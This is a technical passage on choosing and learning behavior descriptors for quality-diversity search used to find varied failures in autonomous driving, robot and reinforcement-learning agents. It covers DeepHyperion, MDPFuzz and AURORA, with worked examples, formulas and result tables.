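The follow-up study by the same research group is a better guide to how stable the ranking is, and in it the pair that had filled 53.4 cells lost its lead. Zohdinasab and colleagues retrained the car's neural network on other roads, replaced the tightest radius with curvature, rescaled the maps, and changed the search so that it more often chose parents whose earlier offspring had won cells. They counted the failing cells in which the car's training drives had shown no failure. Lane position with turn count came first with 20.7 such cells, followed by lane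 position with steering variation (15.5) and steering variation with curvature (12.1). The old search, which they ran again for comparison, did worse than the new one on the first two pairs.

The comparison of the five pairs shows only that, with that car and ten hours of simulation, lane position and steering variation gave an engineer the longest list of failures that count as distinct on the map, whether or not their causes differ. To find out which pair best separates faults, testers could pool the runs from all the searches, place every run on each of the five maps, and have an engineer trace the causes of a sample of failures. The best pair would put failures with different causes in different cells, even if it filled fewer cells.

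### Range, overlap and small changes

A formula can match people's ratings and still make a poor axis, as in the follow-up study's change from radius to curvature. The tightest bend on a nearly straight road can have a radius of hundreds or thousands of meters, so gentle roads, which seldom trouble the car, take up most of a radius scale. Curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius, stays close to zero for all of them.

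The seven crashes from the invented example show the effect. Their tightest bends have radii from 12 to 40 meters. If the axis shows radius from 0 to 1,250 meters in 25 intervals, each interval is 50 meters wide and all seven crashes fall in the first one. If the axis instead shows curvature from 0 to 0.1 per meter, also in 25 intervals, the three roads with the tightest bends (12, 13 and 14 meters) land in three different intervals and the other four share one. The correlation with the ratings was about equally strong for both measures, at 0.58 for radius and −0.60 for curvature. The second is negative only because higher curvature means a less smooth road.

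A tester should work out the smallest and largest possible values of an axis before using it. A value with no natural limit, like the inferred rationality in the robot-arm study, needs a cutoff or a transformation. DeepHyperion instead expands its map whenever a test falls outside the known range, then rescales the grid to the most extreme values found. One road with an extreme value can then stretch the axis so far that the other roads fall into only a few intervals.

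Two axes may also measure nearly the same thing. If they rise and fall together perfectly, tests can reach only 25 cells of a 25 by 25 grid. A road with many turns will often cover many compass directions, so turn count and direction coverage are likely to overlap. Direction coverage passed the rating test, but it appears in none of the five pairs. Testers can compute the correlation between two axes on a few hundred random tests before any search begins. Random tests may miss unusual combinations, such as a road that winds back and forth but keeps heading north, so a high correlation doesn't prove that one axis is redundant. If nobody can construct a test with such a combination by hand, testers should drop one of the axes.

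The last check is whether a slightly altered scenario lands in the same cell or a nearby one, which is when MAP-Elites works best. Turn count can fail this check. A bend counts as a turn only if the road changes direction by more than 5 degrees, so moving a point by a few centimeters can add or remove a turn without visibly changing the road. The tightest radius can fail too, because it depends on a single spot, and one kink gives a gentle road the same value as a road full of hairpins. To check an axis, a tester can take a few dozen scenarios, alter each as the search would, and record how many intervals the value moves. An axis whose value almost never moves is also a poor choice, because the search will have trouble leaving the cells it starts in.

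### When an axis follows severity

Lane position is the car's average distance from the middle of the lane during the drive, and DeepHyperion's severity score depends on its greatest distance from the middle. To reach the cells for cars that drive near the edge, the search has to find roads that push the car toward the edge, and on many of those roads the car also leaves the lane.

In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behavior also tends to lead to better performance. The two signs they give are that each behavior has only a narrow range of quality scores and that neighboring regions of the map have similar best scores. In failure testing the quality score is severity, so an axis is aligned if a search that only looks for new values on it keeps finding failures.

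Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested the idea with their maze-driving robots in three mazes of increasing difficulty. One descriptor was the robot's final position. This is closely aligned with reaching the exit, because a search that keeps finding new end points must eventually find the exit. The other descriptor recorded which of four directions the robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run. It has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible values, and a robot can produce all of them without reaching the exit. They wanted variety in facing direction, so they scored every search on the direction map, whichever descriptor had guided it.

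In the easiest maze, searches guided by facing direction produced the best direction maps of any single-descriptor method. In the hardest maze, searches guided by final position filled the direction map better. Only one version of the direction-guided search ever found the exit there, in 2 of 20 runs, and all the direction-guided versions did worse at solving the maze than an ordinary search that only tried to get closer to the exit. Mazes are hard for that ordinary search too, because a dead end near the exit scores well.

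Using both descriptors at once worked well in all three mazes. The MAP-Elites version keeps two separate maps, draws half of the parents from each, and tries to place every new candidate in both. This takes far fewer cells than combining the descriptors into one map, which would need 102,400 cells for 1,024 facing directions and only 100 final positions.

DeepHyperion's results are consistent with this. All three pairs of axes that included lane position found more failing roads than the two pairs without it, but the totals are noisy, so this is weak evidence at most. The maze experiments searched for good robot controllers, while a tester searches for bad scenarios, so the maze result applies to testing only by analogy.

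The analogy has a drawback that didn't show up in the mazes. An axis that follows severity closely separates failures from passes but does little to separate one failure from another. If a tester used severity itself as an axis, every failure would be at one end of the map. Lane position is less extreme, because a car that drifts along the edge for a minute has a different average from one that drives well and then swerves off. But it follows severity closely enough to explain part of a result from Zohdinasab and colleagues. They computed the share of tests that failed in each cell and marked a cell when the share was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With a 95% interval, a cell in which every test failed needs at least eight tests to qualify. The maps that paired lane position with steering variation and with tightest radius each had a clear region of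 likely failures, while the map of turn count and tightest radius had none. The researchers suggest that features of behavior describe the conditions for failure better than features of roads do. Some of that advantage arises because lane position is close to the definition of failure.

Testers can get the benefit of an aligned axis without the drawback by using it to guide the search and sorting the failures on other axes. Whether they need an aligned axis depends on how hard failures are to find, and Pugh, Soros and Stanley offer two simple checks. If an ordinary search for the most severe test finds failures in run after run, the problem is easy and any sensible axes will do. If it doesn't, the tester can run novelty search, which rewards only new behavior, on a candidate axis. If the axis is aligned, novelty search should find more failures than the ordinary search did.

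In the follow-up study, Zohdinasab and colleagues also capped the severity score at −0.1, so that leaving the lane by a wide margin counts no more than leaving it by a little. Without the cap, the search could keep replacing known failures with more extreme versions under similar conditions. With it, the first clear failure in a cell stays there, as the first timeout did in the robot-arm study.

### How the procedure has fared since

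Developers can also use hand-made axes to generate training data. *DeepAtash* (2023) lets a developer choose one cell of the map and searches for tests in it. When a system in operation meets inputs that were rare in its training data, the developer can generate more inputs of that kind and train the system on them. If an axis doesn't measure the feature it is named for, the developer would be training on the wrong inputs.

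The most direct criticism comes from the same group. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella object that the procedure takes expert labor for every new kind of test and is sometimes impossible. For photographs of a thousand kinds of object, they could not define features that people can name and a formula can measure. They instead take the axes from the internal values of a neural network.

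To compare the two approaches, they measured the impurity of each cell, meaning how mixed its failures and passes are. Impurity is 1 − (p² + q²), where p is the share of the cell's tests that failed and q the share that passed. A cell with only failures or only passes scores 0, one with eight failures and two passes scores 0.32, and an even split scores 0.5. The table gives averages over all filled cells for the digit reader.

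| Axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Discontinuity, boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Rotation, discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Derived from a well-trained digit reader | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| Derived from a poorly trained digit reader | 357.1 | 0.169 |

The purest of the hand-made maps leaves out discontinuity, the axis that matched human ratings best, and uses rotation, which matched them worst of the three. The rating test checks whether a formula measures the named feature, but not whether that feature has anything to do with failure, so a tester needs to check both.

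The map in the last row had the most filled cells but also mixed failures and passes the most, so coverage is a poor way to judge axes. Zohdinasab and colleagues attribute the mixing to the poor network's inability to group similar images. However, the poor network also misread 12% of ordinary test images, against 1% for the good one, and more errors produce more mixed cells whatever the axes are. Impurity can also mislead, because a cell with a single test always scores 0, and an axis that copies severity would score almost perfectly without distinguishing any two causes.

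None of these measures involves the people meant to use the map. For *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (2023), Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella asked software engineering researchers whether hand-made features explained a system's mistakes. One questionnaire showed ten misread digits, and the other showed ten positive film reviews that a program had classified as negative. Each mistake came with three candidate explanations. One gave the input's values on three hand-made axes, which for the reviews were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. The other two highlighted the pixels or words that had most influenced the program. Participants could choose any number of explanations, or none.

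The 29 participants who answered about digits chose the hand-made features in 24% of their answers, and the 19 who answered about reviews chose them in 39%. Participants chose the better of the two highlighting methods more often, in 30% of answers about digits and 66% of answers about reviews. They rejected all three explanations in 28% of cases overall and in 37% of cases about digits. For one misread 5, highlighting showed that the upper part of the digit closed into a loop like that of a 9. Of the 29 participants, 23 chose that explanation and 5 chose the hand-made features, none of which describes a loop.

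The participants were researchers who were not responsible for the programs, and they judged whether an explanation was plausible without having to repair anything. The study also tested single mistakes, while a map is meant to show patterns across many. Even so, the result is discouraging for axes that had passed the rating test, and it suggests adding a quick check. Before a long search, a tester can show a few known failures, with their values on the proposed axes, to people who did not design the axes and ask whether those values point to a plausible cause.

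Testers can also ask outsiders whether tests in one cell look alike. Zohdinasab and colleagues showed paid online participants four images from one cell beside four from different cells and asked which group belonged together. Participants chose the images from one cell in 78.25% of answers. Those images came from a map with derived axes, but the question works just as well for a hand-made map, with replays in place of images. The comparison was easy because the four mixed images came from cells at least nine steps apart. A harder version would use neighboring cells, where testers most need to know whether the boundary marks a real difference.

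## Reducing a long run to a few numbers

An axis that describes what the agent did has to summarize a whole recorded run, which contains much more data than the shape of a road. In Lunar Lander, the spacecraft task that Mazouni and colleagues used, every step of a run produces eight numbers. Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation lists them as the craft's two coordinates, its two speeds, its angle, its rate of turning, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. A run of 1,000 steps therefore contains 8,000 numbers, which a map with two axes reduces to two.

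### Three cars with the same average

In this invented example, three cars leave the road in the tenth second of a drive. Once a second, the simulator records how many meters each car is from the middle of the lane. The edge of the road is 1.9 meters from the middle.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting car | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
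| Swerving car | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weaving car | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The drifting car moves steadily outward, as if its steering pulled to one side. The swerving car stays a meter off center and then jerks off the road. The weaving car swings in and out, a little farther each time. An engineer would look for a different fault in each.

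| Summary of the run | Drifting | Swerving | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Largest distance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Final distance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Seconds spent beyond 1.5 m | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Distance at second 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second in which the car first passes 1.5 m | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Mean change from one second to the next | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.91 |

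A map built on the mean, largest or final distance merges all three failures. The standard deviation and the time spent beyond 1.5 meters separate only the swerving car from the other two. The drifting and weaving cars have the same ten values in a different order, so only a summary that depends on order can distinguish them.

Losing detail can also help a search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, a 2013 paper on groups of simple robots, uses the term "conflation" for giving visibly different behaviors nearly the same descriptor. Conflation leaves fewer behaviors to search, but it can also eliminate a behavior needed for the search to succeed.

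### Means, spreads and extremes

The mean of a measurement x over a run of T steps is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

The mean of a quantity x, measured at each step of a run, shows its usual level but loses the order of events and barely reflects brief ones. If x shifts by some amount during 20 bad steps in a run of 1,000, the mean shifts by only 2% of that amount.

Dividing by the run's length T matters because failures often end a run early, and a plain sum would mostly measure how long the run lasted. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) train groups of agents that solve one task in different ways. Their derivation describes behavior as a sum in which later steps count for less, but when they measure how far apart two agents are, they divide each run's sum by the run's length. Testers have good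 reason to do the same, because a late failure almost vanishes from a sum that gives later steps less weight. If every step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the first step.

The mean can still split one failure over several cells when runs differ in length. Suppose a walking robot leans 0.1 radians until its last 20 steps, when it topples and its lean averages 1.0. If the run lasts 40 steps, the mean lean is 0.55. If the same fall ends a run of 1,000 steps, the mean is 0.12. Averaging only the last 20 steps gives 1.0 both times. The tester then has to choose the length of that window, and a window that is too short leaves out the cause.

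The standard deviation measures how unsteady the agent was:

σ = √(((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_T − x̄)²) / T)

DeepHyperion measures how much the steering varies over a run, which separates smooth driving from jerky driving but discards the direction and timing of the movements. The largest value in a run, max(x₁, …, x_T), preserves a brief event that the mean would dilute, but a single faulty reading can determine it. The maximum can also measure the same thing as severity, as the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane does in DeepHyperion.

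Testers can also measure spread across several agents. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted axes that would work for any task, so they ran 15 agents from the same position in a small video game. One axis was how much the agents' observations varied, and the other was how undecided the agents were about their next action. The researchers compared an archive built on these axes with a list of the 2,500 hardest tests by counting the different observations each test produced. On average, the archive's tests produced more than the list's in Space Invaders (30.9 against 2.3), Asterix (15.0 against 10.6) and Seaquest (16.2 against 11.3), but fewer in Breakout (12.2 against 14.4). Betten and colleagues suggest that their general axes may not fit Breakout, or that its hardest tests were already varied.

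### Final states and events

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used novelty search on robots in mazes, and their main descriptor was where the robot ended up. *Agent Spaces* (2021) gives the formula as b = p_T, the position at the last step. Using only the final state discards the route. This works well for failures that differ in where they happen, such as collisions with different walls, but badly when all failures end alike, because a robot that has fallen over is on the ground whether it tripped or lost its balance.

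A descriptor can instead record the state at a defined event, as the two axes for the spacecraft do:

b = (x_τ, v_τ), where τ is the first step at which the craft touches the ground

Here x is the horizontal position and v is the vertical speed. The descriptor records how the agent touches down and leaves out everything before and after.

Some descriptors are measured at an event, such as landing, that never happens in some runs. If the spacecraft flew out of view without landing, Mazouni and colleagues used the last values observed. A craft that leaves at the side is therefore placed in the same column at the edge of the map as one that lands there. Morel, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Acquisition of a Repertoire of Diverse Grasping Trajectories through Behavior Shaping and Novelty Search*, had a robot arm learn to grasp objects and left the grasp descriptor undefined for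 every attempt that did not end in a grasp. A separate rule decided whether each descriptor applied to an attempt. This works well for collecting good grasps, but a tester who dropped the undefined runs would lose every failure in which the arm never grasped the object. A failure archive therefore needs an extra cell for runs in which the event did not happen.

### Counts

A count of one kind of action is

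n = the number of steps t at which the agent chose action a

A count of actions doesn't record where or in what order they happened. It also grows with the length of the run, so comparing runs of different lengths requires a rate, n/T, where n is the count and T is the run length. The mean of a yes/no signal is already a rate. For example, one measure for Bipedal Walker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, records whether both feet are off the ground. Its mean is the share of the run spent in the air.

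Counting actions can mislead because the same actions have different effects in different places. In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) describe two agents that choose nearly the same actions everywhere, except that one never goes through a doorway and so never sees the other half of the world. The two look almost identical when compared by their actions, but not when compared by the states they visited.

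As one way to compare visited states, Kanervisto and colleagues divided each state variable into ten intervals and computed the share of steps that fell into each combination of intervals. These shares show where the agent spent its time but not in what order. Lunar Lander's eight variables would produce 100 million combinations, far too many for a map.

### How the descriptors fared in Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker and Taxi

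The experiment by Mazouni and colleagues covers three of these types, because each of its tasks had its own kind of descriptor.

| Task | What the search varied | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The push the craft gets at the start, as two numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact |
| Bipedal Walker | A course of 15 sections, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | Mean distance relative to the goal and mean angle of the body |
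| Taxi | Starting points of taxi and passenger and the destination, on an 18 by 13 map | Number of actions to pick up the passenger, and number from there to the drop-off |

The researchers compared random testing with MAP-Elites, novelty search, and MDPFuzz, an earlier testing tool that favors unfamiliar runs. They sorted the results of each 5,000-test search into a 50-by-50 grid, repeated each search with 10 random seeds, and reported medians. The table gives the number of failures found relative to random testing.

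| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The number of cells containing a failure differed clearly from random testing only in Lunar Lander, where it was 138% higher with novelty search and 189% higher with MAP-Elites. The MAP-Elites gain may partly reflect one failure split across several cells, because the final states of the failing runs were up to 30% closer together. Mazouni and colleagues measured closeness by the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbors.

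Their explanation, that varied landings ended in a similar crash, is possible because the descriptor records nothing after first contact. A craft that touches down away from the landing pad can still crash on its way there. MDPFuzz showed the reverse pattern, with similar touchdown positions but failures that ended in places about 10% more varied.

The 30% may overstate the effect, because neighbors get closer whenever a method finds more failures in the same region. If 206% more failures were spread evenly over the same region, neighbors would be about 13% closer in eight dimensions and 43% closer in two. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each method would correct for this. Testers could also record which part of the terrain each craft hit, which would show directly whether the crashes were the same.

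Mazouni and colleagues compared four pairs of measures as axes on Bipedal Walker, all averaged over the run. The measures included distance, body angle, the force on the joints, time in the air, and the angle and speed of the hip. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while novelty search found from about 20% fewer to 90% more. They attribute the difference to MAP-Elites continuing to work on the most severe tests in its archive whatever the axes are, while novelty search uses only the axes to guide its search.

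Switching between the four pairs of axes barely changed how many cells held a failure or how far apart the final states were. This is weak evidence that the choice of axes doesn't matter, because every axis was a mean. If two falls differ only in the order of events, as with the drifting and weaving cars, all four pairs are likely to put them in the same cell. The mean distance axis also partly tracks severity. For a robot that walks at a steady speed, the mean distance covered is half the distance at which it fell, so this axis mostly sorts falls by how early they happened.

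### Snapshots and runs of unequal length

A descriptor that records the state at several moments keeps some of the order that a mean erases. Lehman and Stanley also described their maze robots this way, by position at several times:

b = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N), where p_k is the position at the k-th chosen moment

A descriptor that records two coordinates at five moments has ten components. Dividing each component into ten intervals would make a grid of ten billion cells, so long lists of snapshots are better suited to searches that measure the distance between descriptors. A program can also learn a shorter descriptor from recorded runs, as in *AutoQD* (2025).

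A run that fails at step 60 has no state at step 100, so, as Kanervisto and colleagues point out, step-by-step comparison needs runs of equal length or a rule for combining unequal ones. Padding fills the missing places with a fixed value. *What are my options?* (2025) gives an example in which the program divides the space into cells and writes a run as a list of moves from one cell to the next. The four directions are numbered 1 to 4, and 0 fills the places that a short run never reaches, so the padding cannot be confused with a move.

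Padding a short run with zeros can mislead when the descriptor records measurements, because zero may be a real value. In Lunar Lander the landing pad is at coordinates (0, 0), so padding with zeros makes a craft that crashed early look as if it had come to rest on the pad. Repeating the last state avoids this error, but the descriptor then can't distinguish a craft that crashed from one that stopped safely at the same spot.

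Resampling takes the same number of evenly spaced snapshots from every run, whatever its length. In a run of T steps, the k-th of N snapshots comes from step kT/N, rounded to a whole step. This preserves the shape of the run but not its speed, so a car that drifts off the road in 10 seconds gets the same descriptor as one that does so in 100. Counting back from the failure, with snapshots at steps T, T − 10 and T − 20, keeps the real timing of the last moments. This usually works better for sorting failures because it lines up the same stage of each one. Runs shorter than the window still need padding.

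### The likelihood of a whole run

A tester can also summarize a run by how unfamiliar it is. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, do this with the formula

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × … × [p(s_{M−1}, s_M) / p(s_{M−1})]

where s_t is the state at step t. Each fraction measures how likely the next state is, given the current one. The formula assumes that nothing earlier in the run affects the next state. The tool estimates the probabilities with two statistical models, each a sum of bell-shaped curves, one fitted to single states and one to pairs of consecutive states. If a run scores below 0.01, the tool treats it as new, keeps its scenario for further mutation, and updates the models so that similar runs score higher next time. The calculation takes 0.25 seconds however many runs came before. Comparing a run directly with 1,000 earlier ones took 54 seconds.

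The score uses every state, but it cannot serve as an axis because two runs that are unusual for unrelated reasons can get the same score, and a run's score changes as the models learn. MDPFuzz used the score only to choose which passing scenarios to mutate. It listed crashes without trying to sort them into kinds.

Pang and colleagues reported that the tool found more crashes with this guidance than without it. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024) could not confirm this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found errors in the original program that affected the comparison. For example, in a task where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored the end of each run instead of its starting position. After they corrected the errors, the version without the likelihood model found more faults in three of the four tasks they reran.

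They then rewrote both versions from the published description and ran them on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per search. The version without the model always found at least as many faults as the version with it. It found 175% more in a system that steers aircraft away from collisions and 33% more in a driving simulator. The model more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving, where the simulation is slow. None of the 20 further combinations of settings they tried made the model's guidance worthwhile.

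In the replication, most scores were either close to zero or practically infinite, which helps to explain the failure. This happens because each score is a product of many factors. If each factor in a run of 100 steps is 1.2, the product is about 83 million, and if each is 0.8, it is about 0.0000000002. A small, steady difference in how familiar each step is therefore pushes the score to one extreme, and a threshold of 0.01 becomes a poor test of how new the run is. Averaging the logarithms of the factors would stop the score from growing or shrinking with the length of the run.

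The replication mainly counted faults, but a search can find fewer faults and still find more kinds. In the Taxi experiment, MDPFuzz found 27% fewer failures than random testing, but the final states of those failures were up to 50% farther apart. If failures were spread evenly over Taxi's four state variables, having 27% fewer would increase the distance between them by only about 8%. Favoring unfamiliar runs may therefore increase variety in some tasks, but the gain was large in only one of the three tasks, Taxi.

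### Descriptors that a language model writes

With the summaries above, the tester chooses which moment of the run to measure and which quantity to record. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, have a language model make both choices. They want a robot arm to learn many ways of doing a task, such as grasping a mug, from a one-sentence description.

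One method builds a descriptor from two functions applied in turn, b = g(h(run)). The function h picks one moment from the run, and g measures a quantity at that moment. In response to one prompt, the model proposes four useful moments and writes the code that finds them. In response to another, it proposes four quantities and writes the code that extracts them. It proposes all four items together so that it doesn't repeat itself. If a moment never occurs in a run, the code has to return "None".

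For grasping a mug, the model chose these:

- Moments: the first step, the first contact between gripper and mug, the first step at which the mug no longer touches the table, and the last step.
- Quantities: the position of the gripper, its orientation, the position of the mug, and a pair of flags for contact between gripper and mug and between mug and floor.

Combining each moment with each quantity gives 16 descriptors. The search keeps a separate map for each one, as the maze search did with its two descriptors. The model also writes the success test and three candidate quality scores. The program keeps the score that leads to the most successes in a short trial.

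Garrabé and colleagues measured variety on another map for each task, with axes written by an expert. The table shows how many of that map's cells successful attempts filled, averaged over five searches.

| Task | Expert's descriptor, one map | Model's descriptor, one map | Model's descriptors, 16 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
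| Turn on a hot-water tap | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

In the grasping task, a search guided by the expert's axes did far worse on the expert's map than a search guided by other axes. The expert's descriptor was the position of the gripper when it first touched the mug. Garrabé and colleagues explain that such axes describe useful differences but give the search little guidance early on, because few attempts touch the mug. They expect the expert's axes to catch up in longer searches.

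The comparison does not show that the model writes better descriptors than an expert. Nobody ran the expert's descriptors on several maps at once, so the gain from 16 maps may come mostly from using more maps. When the model wrote a single descriptor, it did clearly better than the expert's in grasping, modestly better in sliding, and no better in the other two tasks. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so a current model might choose better moments.

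The experiment also looked for successes. A tester could use the same prompts with a description of the task and ask for moments that separate failures. The mug example suggests that the resulting map would distinguish three kinds of failure that a mean over the run could easily merge. An arm that never touches the mug has no first contact, one that pushes it along the table makes contact but doesn't lift it, and one that drops it does both.

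Some of the 16 combinations are useless, however. If the mug always starts in the same place, its position at the first step is the same in every run, so a map that uses it as the only axis puts all tests in one cell. Similarly, the flag for contact between gripper and mug is always "yes" at the moment of first contact. A tester can catch such axes by computing every descriptor on a few hundred random runs and discarding those that never vary. Errors in the code are harder to spot, because a function that finds the wrong moment still returns plausible numbers. A tester can check for these errors by replaying a dozen runs and pausing each at the moment the code picked.

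## Learning the axes from data

The language model that Garrabé and colleagues used to write descriptors still had to name a moment and a quantity for each one. A program can avoid naming either by compressing the recordings of the runs and using the compressed version as the descriptor. This helps most with recordings that nobody can reduce to a formula, such as camera images, but the tester doesn't know in advance what the axes will measure.

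Most experiments with learned axes come from robotics, where the goal is to find good controllers. The compression works the same way in a search for failures, but success with controllers is only indirect evidence that learned axes will help find failures.

### Compressing a recording

Much of the later work builds on AURORA, or compares itself with it. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe it as a search that learns its own descriptor with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder E turns a recording x into a short code, z = E(x). The decoder D then tries to rebuild the recording from the code alone, x̂ = D(z). Training adjusts both networks to reduce the rebuilding error

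‖x − x̂‖² = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_m − x̂_m)²

where m is the number of values in the recording. In two of their tasks, the recording was a color picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 values, and the code had ten. The decoder can rebuild the picture only if those ten numbers capture what differs most from one picture to the next, which is why the code can serve as a descriptor.

The search repeats these steps:

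1. The program makes new controllers from those in the archive, as MAP-Elites does, and records their runs.
2. The encoder turns each recording into a code.
3. The program keeps a run if its code is far enough from every code in the archive, or if it beats a similar run on quality. AURORA uses this distance rule in place of a grid.
4. After iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on, the program trains the autoencoder further on the recordings in the archive. The gaps grow because the archive changes less and less.
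5. The retrained encoder gives every recording a new code. The program recomputes all the codes, and at regular intervals it empties the archive and tries to put every elite back. Elites that are now too close to a better one drop out.

Grillotti and Cully ran 20 searches on each of three tasks. For comparison, they ran the same search with a hand-made descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck.

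| Task | Recording | What final position leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in a maze | Picture from above at the end | Nothing |
| Six-legged robot walking for 3 seconds | Picture from above at the end | Tilt of the body, position of the legs |
| Robot arm pushing a puck | 50 positions of the puck | The route of the puck |

On a 40-by-40 grid of final positions, AURORA came close to the hand-made descriptor's coverage in all three tasks. It also separated runs that a descriptor based on final position would merge. The puck reached each area by more varied routes, and the six-legged robot ended in a wider range of tilts, sometimes on its back. But the wider range of tilts appeared only when the code had more than two numbers. With two, AURORA still covered the final positions but lost much of the variety in tilt, so a map small enough to draw on a page may merge behaviors that a longer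 code would separate.

Learned axes can only describe what was recorded. The pictures of the maze and the six-legged robot showed only the final moment, so training could not make the code describe the route. An encoder trained on final pictures therefore merges the same failures as a hand-made final-state axis.

### Learning the cells as well

AURORA learns only the axes, while *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) learns the cells too. It adds a codebook to the encoder, which is a list of points c₁, …, c_K in the space of codes, and each point defines a cell. A run belongs to the cell i for which ‖E(x) − cᵢ‖² is smallest, and the decoder rebuilds the recording from cᵢ instead of the run's own code. Training also pulls the codes and the codebook points toward each other, so the cells move to where the runs are.

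In one of Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis's tasks, a wheeled robot had to reach as many places as possible, with a picture of its final position as the recording and 2,000 learned cells. In an open room, a hand-made grid reached about the same coverage and a better QD-score. In an L-shaped room, the learned cells covered far more. They explain that drawing a grid in which the robot can reach every cell requires knowing the room. With a robot arm, the two methods tied when the arm could move freely, and the learned cells did better when some joints had a restricted range that the hand-made grid did not take into account.

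A tester who doesn't know which combinations of values are possible would benefit in the same way, but would lose the empty cells that suggest where to look next on a hand-made grid. Learned cells form around runs that the search has already produced, so there is no empty cell for a kind of failure that it has never produced.

Training on pictures also biased the model, because the robot took up few pixels and the early runs were very similar, so the researchers removed near-duplicate pictures from the training data. The bias is likely to be worse in failure testing. If the repaired strip of asphalt from the invented driving example covers 40 of a picture's 4,096 pixels, a decoder that always leaves it out can still get 99% of the picture right.

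Units can distort the code too. A position error of 5 meters adds 25 to the rebuilding error, while an angle error of 0.5 radians adds 0.25, so a short code will mostly encode position. Testers can prevent this by rescaling every recorded quantity to the same spread before training.

### Axes that change during the search

Every retraining changes what the axes measure. Two elites from separate cells can then land in the same cell, and the archive drops one of them even though the agent hasn't changed. A run discarded early might have had its own cell on the later axes, but the program can re-file it only if someone saved its recording. A tester who learns axes from data should save every recording, which takes a lot of storage when the recordings are images or video.

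Gradual retraining can also place similar behaviors far apart on the map. In the maze, the picture and the final position contain the same information, yet a two-number version of AURORA gave very different codes to some robots that had stopped almost side by side. When Grillotti and Cully trained a new encoder from scratch on the final archive, the map became much more orderly. On a disordered map of failures, crashes into the same wall could appear far apart, and the tester would count one failure several times.

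Two searches also learn different axes, even when they repeat the same experiment, so the same cell can hold unrelated failures in two archives. The robotics researchers solved this by placing every method's results on one hand-made grid. A tester without such a grid can pool the recordings from all the searches, train one encoder on them, and then use the frozen encoder to assign every run to a cell. Comparing two versions of an agent also requires shared axes.

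Learning the axes also adds settings that can be chosen badly. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis could not exactly reproduce AURORA's published results on a similar wheeled-robot task, even after using the published settings and writing to its developers. The plain version did worse than every other method they tried. It did much better after they limited the codes to between −1 and 1 and let new runs replace old ones regardless of quality for the first 1,000 of 3,000 iterations.

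### A distance with a definition

Training an autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error, but doesn't ensure that codes farther apart represent more different behaviors. *AutoQD* starts with a measure of distance between behaviors and builds axes that approximate that distance.

The definition uses an agent's occupancy measure, the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state s and action a:

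ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P is the probability of that combination at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps slightly less weight. Two agents with the same occupancy measure behave the same way if the state contains everything that affects what happens next and each agent chooses its actions from the current state alone.

To compare two occupancy measures, the method applies a list of functions to every state and action, averages the results for each agent, and takes the distance between the averages. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable infinite list it is zero only if the two measures are identical, and *AutoQD* approximates that list with D random waves, known as random Fourier features:

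φ(s, a) = √(2/D) × [cos(w₁·(s, a) + b₁), …, cos(w_D·(s, a) + b_D)]

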